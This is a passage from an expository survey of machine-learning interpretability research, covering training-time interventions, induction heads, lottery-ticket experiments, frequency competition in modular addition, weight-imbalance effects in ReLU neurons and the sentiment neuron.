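Clamping and removal affect neuron 1 immediately because they change the score and therefore the error that every weight learns from. The other interventions affect it one step later, when the score is 1.26 in the ordinary run, 1.23 with a frozen weight or a blocked gradient, and 1.20 with the penalty.

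Experimenters often want to measure such effects on other neurons. The problem is disturbances unrelated to the component's function. The gradient from a strong penalty can overwhelm the gradient from the main loss, as may have happened with the selectivity penalty. Training may also reduce a penalty by moving the function somewhere the penalty doesn't apply. A clamp can supply later layers with values that no real neuron would produce.

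An intervention can go on affecting training after the experimenter has switched it off, because optimizers can carry information about past gradients forward. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, scales each weight's steps using a running average of that weight's past squared gradients. If the average decays by a factor of 0.999 per step, half of an unusual gradient's contribution to the average remains after 693 steps.

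*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) lists this among the possible side effects of its experiment, which mixed the activations of different training examples while a network was learning. For that reason, its latest version replaces "causal" with "interventional". The caution is sensible, although such an experiment does provide causal evidence about the combined effect of the mixing and the changes it caused. It doesn't show which of these produced the result.

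The timing of an intervention can reverse its effect. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a small language model by giving some of its training data more or less weight. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes experiments that gave extra weight to the same kind of data at different times. In the ordinary run, the model's induction score peaked at around step 9,000. Extra weight between steps 4,000 and 4,500, or between 5,000 and 5,500, made the score rise quickly. Extra weight early in training delayed the heads or stopped them from forming. Any claim that some data helps a component develop should therefore include the period of training in which it helps.

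An intervention that works at first may also stop working later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends retesting the model to check that a suppressed capability doesn't re-emerge as training continues.

### Eight heads that can each learn the task

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used both ablation after training and interventions during training. Their network was a transformer, the design used in modern language models, with two layers of eight attention heads and no ordinary hidden neurons. It was small enough to train on a laptop in about seven minutes.

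The network received images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Each sequence showed two characters with different labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give its label. The five possible labels were reassigned in each sequence, so the network could succeed only by using the examples. For a long time it guessed between the two labels it had just been shown and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer.

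All eight heads in that layer behaved to some extent like induction heads, and Head 3 was the strongest. Removing Head 3 from the trained network lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. But when Singh and colleagues removed the other seven and kept only Head 3, the network still reached about 98% accuracy. The remaining heads could together make up for the loss of Head 3, so removing one head at a time had not shown what each could do.

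Neither test shows whether the network needed several heads to learn. Singh and colleagues therefore retrained it from the same starting weights once for each of the eight heads in the second layer, with only that head active in the layer throughout training. All eight networks learned the task almost perfectly, but the abrupt improvement came later than in the full network. The additional heads had sped up learning but were not necessary for near-perfect performance.

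Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and was also the first to emerge in the full network. This suggests that the heads compete, and the one that learns fastest takes over most of the task. The other heads follow this pattern less closely. For example, Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest when trained alone. Its development seems to depend on which other heads are present, so how fast a head learns alone is a poor predictor of how it develops in the full network.

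### Clamping the parts of a circuit

Singh and colleagues next asked why the improvement was so abrupt. Their idea can be illustrated with three numbers, a, b and c, whose product should equal 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc)·bc. If all three start at 0.1, this product is about 0.01, and the numbers barely change. As each number grows, the others change faster, and the loss suddenly falls. If the experimenter holds b and c at 1 from the start, the product becomes 1 − a, which begins at 0.9 and shrinks smoothly. So an abrupt change can come from several parts that would each learn smoothly if the others were already in place.

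Singh and colleagues looked for such parts in the real network by clamping activations, which means fixing them at chosen values throughout training while the rest of the network learned. In the induction circuit, a head in the first layer attends to the previous item in the sequence and copies information about it forward. A head in the second layer uses this information to find the label that followed the matching character, then copies that label to the output. The experiments used the circuit that runs through Head 3.

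| What they clamped to work perfectly | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| nothing | abruptly, over about 200,000 iterations |
| attention to the previous item | abruptly, much as before |
| the whole first-layer stage | abruptly, over about 75,000 iterations |
| everything except copying the label | smoothly |
| only copying the label | after a short plateau, over about 50,000 iterations |
| the first-layer stage and copying the label | almost smoothly |

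From these results they identified three interacting subcircuits: the first-layer stage, the matching of characters, and the copying of labels. Earlier researchers had often suspected the first two but assumed that copying was easy to learn. The division also explained why adding more kinds of character or more labels to the data delayed the abrupt improvement. When the other parts were clamped, more kinds of character slowed only the matching, and more labels slowed only the copying.

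Singh and colleagues found that copying developed smoothly only when the other components worked perfectly from the start of training. Saved checkpoints from an ordinary run would not have revealed this. When the researchers inserted a perfect attention pattern into each of those checkpoints, the loss still fell abruptly, even when copying was the only step the network had to perform itself. In an ordinary run, copying develops alongside imperfect components, so its progress reflects theirs.

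Clamping has the opposite limitation, because it shows how hard a part is to learn when everything else is already in place, which never happens in ordinary training. Some clamps also made the task easier by keeping apart signals that the network would normally have to separate itself. When Singh and colleagues made all the first-layer heads attend to the previous item, learning became much slower, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying. In another test, they forced a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label. The network still learned the task, by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. A clamp can therefore lead a network to learn a mechanism that it would not have learned in ordinary training.

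### Why frozen weights misled

A seemingly simpler test is to freeze a trained first layer and train only the second, but the result can depend on which seed the first layer came from. Singh and colleagues took first layers from three trained networks, which had started from seeds 5, 6 and 7. All three networks had learned the task, so each first layer worked. The researchers paired each one with a new second layer that had the starting weights of seed 5. Learning was much faster with the first layer from seed 5 than with the other two.

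Part of the difference between seeds 5 and 6 came from how well the first layer's frozen weights happened to fit the second layer's starting weights. A layer can pass on the same information in many different forms. Suppose one first layer sends its signal through channel 1 and another sends an equally good signal through channel 2. If the second layer starts with a weight of 0.3 on channel 1 and 0.01 on channel 2, it receives the first signal 30 times as strongly as the second. Someone who had tried only seed 5 would have concluded that a working first layer makes the rest very easy to learn, whereas someone who had tried only seed 6 would have found a much smaller benefit.

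Singh and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing a computation's output instead of the weights that produced it. For example, they set a head's attention to fall entirely on the correct item, which means the same thing whichever channels the network uses. This is harder to do for a hidden neuron, because its activation often has no agreed correct value. The experimenter would first need a well-tested account of what the neuron computes.

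### Suppressing attention to grammar

In larger networks, it is often impossible to specify a component's correct output, so researchers use a training penalty instead. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. In ordinary training, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly. Soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling steeply, the model's grammatical ability began to improve quickly. They measured that ability with pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

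The sequence suggests that syntactic attention leads to grammatical ability, but a comparison between finished models suggested otherwise. Across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight that any head gives from one word to the other, added up over both directions. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. They trained three seeds for each setting and compared the models after 100,000 steps:

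| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar | General language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training lowered accuracy on grammar by seven points. The suppressed models still kept 17 of the 24 points by which ordinary models beat guessing, which supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. They acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it needs.

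Promoting syntactic attention did not improve grammar, and it greatly worsened the loss. This would make sense if the model needed a certain amount of syntactic attention and gained nothing from more. It would also explain the missing correlation across seeds, because if all 25 ordinary models had enough, the remaining differences would not affect grammar. A property can therefore matter to development even when it does not predict which finished models are better.

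The effect also depended on when the suppression ended. Models released from it after 3,000 steps developed syntactic attention sooner and more strongly than ordinary ones. Their loss was also slightly lower, but this is weak evidence of a benefit, because Chen and colleagues chose this release time for its low loss at the same checkpoint, and the advantage faded in longer runs. The worst release time was around step 6,000, when the suppressed models were abruptly learning another strategy that seems to rely more on distant words. Models released later were harmed less, but their syntactic attention never rose sharply.

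The penalty might have harmed grammar in some way other than by suppressing syntactic attention. It did no lasting harm in the first 3,000 steps, since models recovered after brief suppression. Chen and colleagues also found that grammar improved after syntactic attention rose, even when they shifted the timing of that rise. But penalizing attention between linked words may affect other things on which both syntactic attention and grammar might depend, such as attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues accept that the true cause may be a closely related pattern. A control with an equally strong penalty on attention between unrelated words, like the random masking that Şahin and colleagues used, would help settle this.

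### The same test at successive checkpoints

Rerunning training is expensive, so several researchers have instead intervened in saved checkpoints of existing models. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) did this at eight checkpoints for each of six Pythia language models, which ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, Xun trained probes to find the direction in the residual stream that best revealed a particular piece of information about the answer. Xun then pushed the activations along that direction and compared the effect on the model's answer with that of equally large pushes in random directions.

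The probes were almost perfect in every model from the earliest checkpoint tested, step 1,000. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, pushing along the probe's direction had an effect within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, the push made the correct answer less likely. In the fifth, the largest model at step 8,000, it made the correct answer clearly more likely, but that effect was gone by step 16,000.

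If the pushes had no effect, about two of the 48 results would fall outside this range by chance, so the one improvement may be due to chance. Four harmful effects so close together are harder to explain that way. The test was also less sensitive in larger models. In the two largest, random pushes typically changed the answer score by about 0.03, while the largest average effect of a probe's direction in the study was 0.016.

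Pushing along these directions hardly ever helped, even at the end of training, so the results do not fully support the claim in the paper's subtitle that representations become readable "before they become causal". They do show that a probe's success at a checkpoint is weak evidence that its direction can be used to control the model at that stage. The model may have used the same information in a form that pushing along one direction at one place did not affect.

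Other components have strong effects that change during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) used the same kind of naming task as Makelov and colleagues. A prompt mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gave a drink to, so the right next word is "Mary". For a period early in training, Pythia models rate the repeated name, "John", as more likely. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model rated the right name as more likely only 31.7% of the time, although its general ability to predict text was improving. The same dip appeared in nine more runs with different seeds, starting weights or data orders.

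To find the cause, they replaced the activations at the second "John" with those from a sentence that had a different name there. They measured the model's preference as the score of the right name minus the score of the repeated one:

| Checkpoint | Normal preference | After replacement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.75 | +0.20 | +0.95 |
| End of training | +3.79 | −0.33 | −4.12 |

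The same intervention helped the early model and harmed the finished one. Random activations of the same size had nearly the same effects, so the effects came mainly from losing the original activations rather than from the name that replaced them.

Two groups of attention heads account for much of the change. At step 2,000, a set of 21 heads copied the repeated name towards the output, and replacing their outputs with averages raised the preference for the right name by 0.80. In the finished model, another head gives 93% of its attention to the second "John" and lowers the score of that name. At step 2,000, this head gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention.

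Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the finished head's weights into the early model. This raised the preference from −0.75 to +0.85, or 35% of the way to its final value. In models with 410 million and a billion parameters, the same procedure covered 68% and 41% of the distance. This one head's learned weights are therefore enough to correct many of the early model's mistakes, though other components must also contribute to the recovery. Studying only the finished model would reveal the suppression but not the earlier period in which copying dominated.

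### A role at one moment

All these checkpoint experiments measure what a component does in the network at that checkpoint. They don't measure how it affects later training, which can be completely different. For example, ablating a neuron whose output weight is zero doesn't change the score. But if the neuron is active and the score is wrong, the next step of gradient descent changes that weight, and the neuron then affects how the network develops.

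A component that harms the model's answers at one checkpoint may likewise be useful for what the model learns later. Replacing the copying heads' outputs at step 2,000 improves the model's answers at that step. But Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful to learn only once copying has made the repeated name a strong candidate. If so, a model trained without those copying heads might never develop the head that later corrects them. The training data could also explain why copying develops before suppression, without either depending on the other.

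As Dahiya and Blondin say, deciding between these explanations requires changing the data or intervening during training. One could start three identical runs from step 1,000 and leave the first unchanged. In the second, the copying heads would be held at their average output until step 5,000 and then released. The third would do the same to an equal number of unrelated heads. If the suppressing head still developed on schedule without copying, its development didn't depend on copying. If it appeared late or not at all, and the third run developed normally, then early copying helped produce the head that corrects it.

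## Does a neuron's starting state decide what it becomes?

An experimenter can intervene even before the first training step, when the program draws the starting weights at random. All neurons in a fully connected layer receive the same inputs and follow the same update rule, so two neurons with identical starting weights would stay identical throughout ordinary training. In one sense, then, the starting weights must explain why neurons end up with different roles. It is much harder to find out which property of those weights gives a particular neuron its role.

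### Winning tickets

The best-known experiments on this question concern individual weights, not neurons. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network, removed the smallest weights in each layer, and reset the rest to their initial values. They then retrained this sparse network, usually repeating the cycle several times. For comparison, they kept the same pattern of remaining weights, called the mask, but gave those weights new random initial values.

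When 21% of the weights were left in a small network that recognized handwritten digits, the reset version reached its lowest loss on held-out images 2.51 times faster than the redrawn version and was half a percentage point more accurate. The redrawn networks fell below the full network's accuracy at about this size, while the reset ones did so only when about 3% of the weights remained.

Frankle and Carbin called these sparse networks "winning tickets" because they had apparently received good starting weights by chance. They also conjectured, but did not test, that ordinary training finds and trains a subset of the network that has good starting weights. If so, a component's starting weights would largely determine whether it becomes important.

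### Redrawing the weights without loss

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, made the same comparison in larger image networks and found that the result depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. With 80% of the weights removed in a single round, the accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Learning rate | Reset weights | Redrawn weights |
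|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.74% | 93.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 90.92% | 89.71% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 91.83% | 91.69% |

The original weights helped only at the lower learning rate, where all four networks were less accurate than at the higher one. Liu and colleagues suggest that small steps leave the final weights close to their starting values, so the starting values matter more. Frankle and Carbin had also found that winning tickets in deeper networks were sensitive to the learning rate. At high rates, they could find winning tickets only by raising the rate gradually at the start of training.

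Liu and colleagues also removed whole channels, the "neurons" of a convolutional network, keeping only those with the largest trained weights. Resetting the remaining channels to their original starting weights gave no advantage over drawing new random ones at either learning rate. In VGG-16 at the higher rate, for example, accuracy was 93.62% with the original weights and 93.60% with new ones. The channels whose weights grew large had evidently not started with weights that were any better for the network's final accuracy.

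The original weights may still matter when very few are left. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a 2019 follow-up, VGG-19 matched the full network with up to 99% of its weights removed when it used the original weights, but only up to 80% when the weights were redrawn. Yet Liu and colleagues found almost no gap between original and redrawn weights at the higher learning rate, even with 95% removed, so the amount of pruning doesn't fully explain the conflict.

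### What a redraw changes

Even a large gap in results between reset and redrawn weights would not show which property of the original weights mattered, because a redraw changes their signs and sizes, the inputs each neuron responds to, and the balance between its incoming and outgoing weights.

Redrawing the weights also breaks their match with the mask. *One ticket to win them all* (2019) points out that a winning ticket contains information in both the values of its weights and the structure of its mask. Suppose a neuron's two incoming weights start at +0.2 and −0.3 and end at +1.5 and −1.2, so the mask keeps both. Resetting them gives both the right sign for their final role, but redrawing them does so only one time in four. The redrawn network may then do worse because its mask came from other weights, even if the original draw was no luckier than average.

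In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found that the signs of the starting weights mattered much more than their exact sizes in four small image networks. They redrew the weights left after pruning, shuffled them within each layer, or set them all to the same size. With random signs, none of these networks trained as well as the original ticket. All three methods worked better when every weight kept its original sign, and weights of a single size then did about as well as the original values.

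Later studies identified other factors that a simple redraw mixes together:

- *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) transferred a mask and the signs of *trained* weights to new random networks, which could then generalize well. Trained signs carry information from the first training run, so this doesn't show that the first network had a lucky start.
- *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) proposes that masks fail on new weights because the two networks are not aligned, and reorders the mask to match the new network.
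- *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) studied networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight. In two convolutional networks, redrawing the weights or shuffling the mask within each layer gave accuracy comparable to the winning ticket's. Both changes preserve the share of weights kept in each layer, which seems to be an important part of the ticket.

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) examined the places in a small network where a feature eventually formed and counted how many were almost in their final pattern before training. The share was 69.3% for winning tickets and 54.6% for random masks. This fits the idea of a lucky start, but some match is expected when the mask comes from training the same starting weights.

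Most of these experiments also judged the starting weights by the accuracy of the whole network, but two networks can be equally accurate even when their corresponding neurons have different roles. To find out what determines a neuron's role, researchers need a task whose possible features are known in advance and starting weights that differ in one chosen respect, a setup called controlled initialization.

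### Numbers on a circle

Modular addition suits such experiments well. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. With p = 7, the answer to 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

On a clock face with seven hours, the number n lies n/7 of the way round. Adding numbers then means adding angles. The numbers 5 and 4 give 5/7 + 4/7 = 9/7 of a turn, which is the same position as 2/7. A network that places numbers on a circle therefore doesn't need a separate rule for finding the remainder.

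The numbers can be placed around the circle in more than one way. At frequency k, the number n lies kn/7 of a turn round the circle. At frequency 2, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 lie at 0, 2/7, 4/7 and 6/7 of a turn, and 4 lies at 8/7, which is the same position as 1/7. Adding two numbers still corresponds to adding their angles. Frequencies k and 7 − k, such as 2 and 5, give the same circle in opposite directions, so there are only three different circles for p = 7, and (p − 1)/2 for any odd prime p.

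The Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a list of numbers contains. Any list of p values, even a random one, is the sum of a constant and one wave for each frequency:

value(n) = c + Σ_k A_k cos(2πkn/p + φ_k)

Here A_k is the wave's magnitude and φ_k is its phase, which sets where the wave peaks. Random starting weights contain every frequency, usually at similar strengths. A researcher can therefore list all the candidate features before training, measure each one, and change one without affecting the others.

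### Making one frequency stronger

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, did this with networks that added numbers modulo 59, for which there are 29 frequencies. Each number entered the network as an embedding, a learned list of 128 values, which passed through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The study examined frequencies in the embedding, not neurons. After training, usually only three to five frequencies remained strong, and the others had faded almost completely.

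The team first took ten random embeddings and trained a network from each 50 times, with new starting weights in the other layers and new training examples. Frequencies that started stronger survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. The random draw rules out an outside confounder, but a strong frequency might also differ in other ways, such as how closely its points form a circle.

Ding and colleagues scaled one frequency in a random embedding up or down, leaving its shape and the rest of the embedding unchanged, and then trained the network. The frequency nearly always survived when it started much stronger than the average of the others and rarely survived when it started much weaker, so initial strength affects survival by itself.

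A frequency's starting strength does not completely determine whether it survives, however. In another experiment, two frequencies started with noticeable strength and all the others started close to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but the network sometimes revived frequencies that had started near zero instead of keeping the second. A network that started with only the strongest frequency from the end of an earlier run ended up with four. A network that started with the two strongest from an earlier run solved the task using just those two, but with two randomly chosen frequencies it ended up with at least three. Whether a frequency survives therefore depends partly on whether the others are good enough for the task.

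The competition also depends on weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Without it, all the frequencies survived and the network failed on new examples.

The change in a frequency's strength over the first few steps also helped predict its survival. A simple classifier that used initial strength and this early change was right 83.8% of the time. But the early change depends on the rest of the network, and the team did not vary it independently, so the evidence that it affects survival is weaker. It was unclear whether frequencies that started out more circular survived more often.

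### How a neuron settles on one frequency

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of competition inside single neurons. The network had one hidden layer of 512 neurons and added numbers modulo 23, for which there are 11 frequencies. Each neuron had 23 incoming weights, one for each number, and 23 outgoing weights, one for each possible answer.

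A neuron's weights contained all 11 frequencies before training, but only one remained afterwards. The incoming weights then followed the wave α cos(2πkn/p + φ) and the outgoing weights followed β cos(2πkn/p + ψ), with ψ = 2φ.

The phase doubles because the neurons in the mathematical analysis square their input. For the numbers x and y, such a neuron adds two values of its incoming wave and squares the sum. Squaring a wave doubles its angle, so the result contains cos(2πk(x + y)/p + 2φ). The outgoing wave supports the answer x + y best when its phase ψ equals 2φ, so the difference Δ = 2φ − ψ measures how misaligned the two sets of weights are.

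Early in training, each frequency in each neuron approximately follows these equations:

- dα/dt = 2pαβ cos Δ
- dβ/dt = pα² cos Δ
- dΔ/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin Δ

He and colleagues print a minus sign inside the last bracket, but their separate equations for φ and ψ give a plus. If the starting magnitudes are equal, the misalignment shrinks with either sign.

The first two equations show that a frequency grows faster the larger it already is and the better it is aligned. If Δ is more than 90°, the frequency shrinks at first. Δ moves towards zero according to the third equation, which speeds up growth.

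Suppose two frequencies in a neuron start at the same very small magnitude, one perfectly aligned and the other misaligned by 60°. According to these equations, when the first has grown 100-fold, the second has grown only about ninefold. But the misaligned frequency would overtake the aligned one if it had started more than about 8% stronger. A small difference in initial magnitude can therefore outweigh a large difference in alignment.

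None of the equations contains a term for any other frequency, so the frequencies do not affect one another at this stage. Removing the leading frequency would not help the others.

He and colleagues proved that if all frequencies start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment will, with high probability, come to dominate the neuron. Their evidence for the role of magnitude comes from simulations in which they varied both starting magnitude and misalignment. Frequencies that started larger and better aligned were larger after the same amount of training.

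The analysis assumes that:

- the starting weights are very small, so the network at first considers all answers about equally likely
- the neurons square their input
- the training data include every possible pair of numbers
- training follows gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Neurons also specialized in one frequency in experiments with ordinary random weights, the AdamW optimizer and ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. A ReLU neuron that started with one frequency mostly kept that frequency, though weak traces appeared at its multiples. The result seems to hold beyond the idealized case, at least for this task.

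The starting weights here affect which frequency a neuron learns, but probably not whether the network learns to add. With 512 neurons and only 11 frequencies, many neurons represented each frequency. Giving one neuron different starting weights would change the frequency it learns without much effect on the network's accuracy.

### Eight neurons with identical features

In modular addition, the competing frequencies already differ in strength or phase before training. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, removed these visible differences by using neurons that start with the same feature and make the same contribution to the output. These neurons still end up with completely different roles.

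The network computes f(x) = Σ a_i [w_i·x]₊, where w_i is neuron i's incoming weight vector, a_i is its outgoing weight, and [z]₊ means max(0, z). The target is the output of a single ReLU neuron with direction u. All eight neurons start with the same direction, 45° away from u, and contribute one eighth each. At least one neuron has to turn towards u for the network to match the target.

A neuron's contribution depends on its direction and on the product a‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Doubling the outgoing weight and halving all the incoming ones changes nothing about what the neuron contributes. Physicists call this kind of freedom a gauge symmetry, hence the paper's title. Wang used it to vary only δ = a² − ‖w‖², which measures the imbalance between outgoing and incoming weights:

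| | a | ‖w‖ | Contribution a‖w‖ | δ | Turning factor a/‖w‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen neuron | 5.66 | 0.022 | 0.125 | +32 | 256 |
| Each of the other seven | 0.022 | 5.66 | 0.125 | −32 | 0.004 |

After training, the chosen neuron pointed along u and produced the whole output, while the contributions of the other seven had fallen towards zero. When all eight started with δ = +32 instead, they all turned towards u and kept equal shares of the output. The two networks computed the same function before training and converged to the same function, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

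Examining the neurons before training would not have revealed which one would win, because all eight responded to the same inputs and removing any one of them would have reduced the output by one eighth. Moving the positive imbalance to another neuron makes that neuron win instead.

### Why δ stays the same and controls turning

Let B be the average, over all inputs, of the network's error multiplied by [s·x]₊, where s is the neuron's direction. Under gradient flow, the two sizes change as follows:

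- da/dt = −‖w‖B
- d‖w‖/dt = −aB

By the chain rule, a² changes at the rate 2a·(−‖w‖B), and ‖w‖² changes at the rate 2‖w‖·(−aB). These rates are equal, so a² − ‖w‖² stays constant.

This is only approximately true with finite steps. Suppose a = 3 and ‖w‖ = 1, so δ = 8. If B = −1 and the step size is 0.01, a rises to 3.01 and ‖w‖ to 1.03. δ is then 9.0601 − 1.0609 = 7.9992.

The imbalance sets how fast the neuron turns because the error is multiplied by the outgoing weight a before it reaches the incoming weights w. A larger a therefore produces a larger change in w, and a change of a given size turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one. The turning speed is therefore proportional to a/‖w‖. At the start, the chosen neuron turns about 65,000 times as fast as each of the others.

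The size of a neuron's contribution, unlike its direction, changes at a rate proportional to a² + ‖w‖², which is about 32 for all eight neurons. The seven slow neurons can therefore become stronger or weaker quickly, but they can hardly change direction.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

A faster start would not normally be enough to keep the other neurons from learning the feature. They could keep turning after the chosen neuron had finished and eventually take a share of it. Wang proved that even a neuron with a large negative δ learns the feature if it trains alone, although the time it needs relative to a neuron with a positive δ of the same size grows with the square of the imbalance. Eight neurons with the same negative δ would also share the feature equally.

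In the mixed network, the slow neurons fail because all eight neurons learn from the same error. As the chosen neuron turns towards u, the error shrinks, and so does the force that turns the others. Once the chosen neuron is close to the target, the error falls exponentially, so the slow neurons turn only by a small further angle, however long training continues. In simulations with δ = ±32, they turned by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree after the chosen neuron had taken over.

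The slow neurons are then stuck pointing about 45° away from u. Anything they contribute in that direction adds error, so training reduces it, and their size can change quickly. Their outgoing weights approach zero, while their incoming weight vectors keep a length of about 5.66.

Such a neuron still responds strongly to inputs. For the normally distributed inputs in this experiment, its activation has a correlation of about 0.64 with the network's output, even though removing it would have almost no effect. Neuron 2 in the spam network also combined a clear correlation with a zero outgoing weight, and here training produces that combination.

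In this case, the leading neuron slows the others by removing the error from which they would have learned. In the early competition between frequencies in modular addition, the leading frequency does not slow the others. The attention heads that Singh and colleagues studied resembled these neurons in one respect, since each could learn the task alone but one ended up doing most of it when they trained together.

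### Two features and different starting directions

The proof requires normally distributed inputs, one target feature, identical starting directions no more than 60° from the target, and a large enough imbalance. Wang also proved a version for gradient descent with sufficiently small steps. In simulations with finite samples, the chosen neuron won in every run.

A further experiment gave eight neurons different starting directions and two features to learn. In each run, Wang gave two neurons a positive imbalance and the other six a negative one. Each assignment was tested with 20 seeds at each of three imbalance sizes:

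| Starting directions of the two chosen neurons | Runs in which they took one feature each |
|---|---|
| One fairly close to each feature | 20 of 20 at every size |
| One on each side, but farther from the features | 20 of 20 at every size |
| Both nearer the first feature | 15, 17 and 17 of 20 |

In the second row, the chosen neurons took both features even though other neurons typically started closer to them, so the imbalance can outweigh an advantage in direction. The starting direction still matters, because other neurons kept part of the second feature in the failed runs in the last row.

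### Do larger networks behave this way?

These experiments show that a neuron's starting weights can decide its role, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because Wang set extreme imbalances by hand. The chosen neuron's outgoing weight was 256 times as large as its incoming weight vector, and for the others the ratio was reversed. Neurons in a layer with ordinary random weights usually differ much less. To find out whether such small differences matter, researchers would need to measure δ across many ordinary networks and then alter it by realistic amounts.

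The effect also depends on the training method. Weight decay of strength λ halves δ every 0.35/λ units of training time. A neuron with a large positive imbalance may already have learned its feature by then, but a slow neuron's δ can change considerably before the neuron has finished turning. AdamW doesn't generally keep δ constant either, because it rescales the step for each weight separately. Wang notes that an optimizer whose updates fully preserve the rescaling symmetry would remove the effect, because both versions of the network would compute the same function throughout training.

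Part of the result extends to deeper ReLU networks without normalization layers. Dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 4 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 4 leaves the network's function unchanged. Immediately after this rescaling, the direction of the incoming weights changes 16 times as fast as before, and the direction of the outgoing weights changes one sixteenth as fast. Wang proved nothing about where such a network ends up, since the other layers also change during training.

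These studies are also limited because the researchers all knew the possible features in advance. Ding and colleagues could strengthen one frequency because the mathematics of modular addition gives a complete list of possible frequencies. They say that extending the work to more complex models remains a challenge. No complete list of features exists for a language model, so a researcher can't find and strengthen, say, the beginnings of a feature for French in its random starting weights.

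Rescaling is a more practical test for larger networks because it does not require such a list. A researcher could take a deep ReLU network, choose neurons at random, and rescale half of them by a factor of 4 and the other half by a factor of 1/4. A control run would start from the same weights without rescaling. If the first group more often learned features that the finished network depended on, the rescaling would have caused the difference. Because neurons in the same network learn from a shared error, the comparison would need several random seeds.

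## Have the best-known claims about single neurons survived causal tests?

Researchers have no list of the features a language model might learn, so they usually name its neurons after training, based on the inputs that activate them or the outputs that change with them. They have named neurons for sentiment, facts, particular languages and, more recently, hallucination. Later tests supported part of each older claim, but usually less than the name suggests. Claims about neurons that recur across networks, and about small circuits of ordinary neurons, have held up better in tests.

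### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, updated its 4,096 units after each byte, and was trained only to predict the next byte. They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews using the units' values at the end of each review.

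One unit's values on reviews from the film site IMDB fell into two clear groups, and a threshold on this unit alone classified the sentiment of 92.30% of the reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 units raised the accuracy to 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took this small difference to suggest that almost all of the model's information about sentiment was in one unit.

That doesn't follow. The other 4,095 units would also add little if they contained the same information again, just as neuron B would hardly improve a prediction of anger that already used neuron A. To distinguish these cases, one has to take the unit away, which is what Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did. They trained a new classifier for each set of units:

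| Units given to the classifier | Short film reviews | Full-length IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 91.46% |

The classifier did about as well without the sentiment neuron as with it. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron on the short reviews. Those classifiers had the advantage of using 100 units instead of one, but Donnelly and Roegiest also found other single units that performed comparably to the sentiment neuron. The neuron was not a fluke of one training run, however, because a strongly predictive unit appeared again when they retrained the language model, this time with positive and negative reversed.

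None of this shows whether the language model depends on the neuron, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model. Radford and colleagues tested whether the neuron affects the text the model generates by fixing its value at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. The samples they published were mostly favourable at 1 and mostly unfavourable at −1, although some of the unfavourable ones included praise.

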